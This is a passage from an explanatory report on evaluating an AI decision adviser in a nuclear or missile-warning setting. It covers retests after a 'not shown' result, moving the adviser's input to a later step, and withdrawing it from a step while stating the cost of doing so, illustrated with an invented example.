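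**Retest.** A retest is the right recommendation when a result is "not shown" or after a repair. If staff correctly predicted 65 of 100 recommendations, the same rate as before, the interval would narrow to about 56% to 74%. All of it would be below the 75% floor, so "not shown" would become "missed". Boardman and McNeish also call for continued review after a model is retrained or moved to a new operating environment. While the retest is pending, a government should hold back an adviser it has not yet introduced. If the adviser is already in service, switching it off abruptly may be more dangerous than keeping it in use alongside human analysts.

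**The advice could enter at a different step.** In the invented example, the analysts could assess the signals themselves in 8 minutes while the adviser works in parallel, and see its answer only afterwards. If resolving any differences took 2 more minutes, the leader would have 30 − 2 − 8 − 2 − 3 − 5 = 10 minutes to deliberate, one less than now, but she would get a human assessment that the adviser had not shaped. The adviser could also stop drawing up the list of options and instead look for gaps in a list that people had written. Either change would create a new arrangement that needs its own tests.

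An assessor should recommend **withdrawing the adviser from a step** if officials still fall below a required minimum after a change, or if nobody can devise a test for that step. The government could keep the rest of the system, for example by removing the recommendation to alert or hold but keeping the software that combines radar and satellite data. The nuclear respondents to the Tkeshelashvili survey made a similar distinction, placing some trust in current AI for protective functions in a nuclear crisis but very little for command authority. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

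An assessor who recommends withdrawing the adviser should state the downside in the same recommendation. Without the adviser, the invented officials failed to alert in 6 of 10 real attacks. They may now miss more if their human analysts have since left or fallen out of practice.
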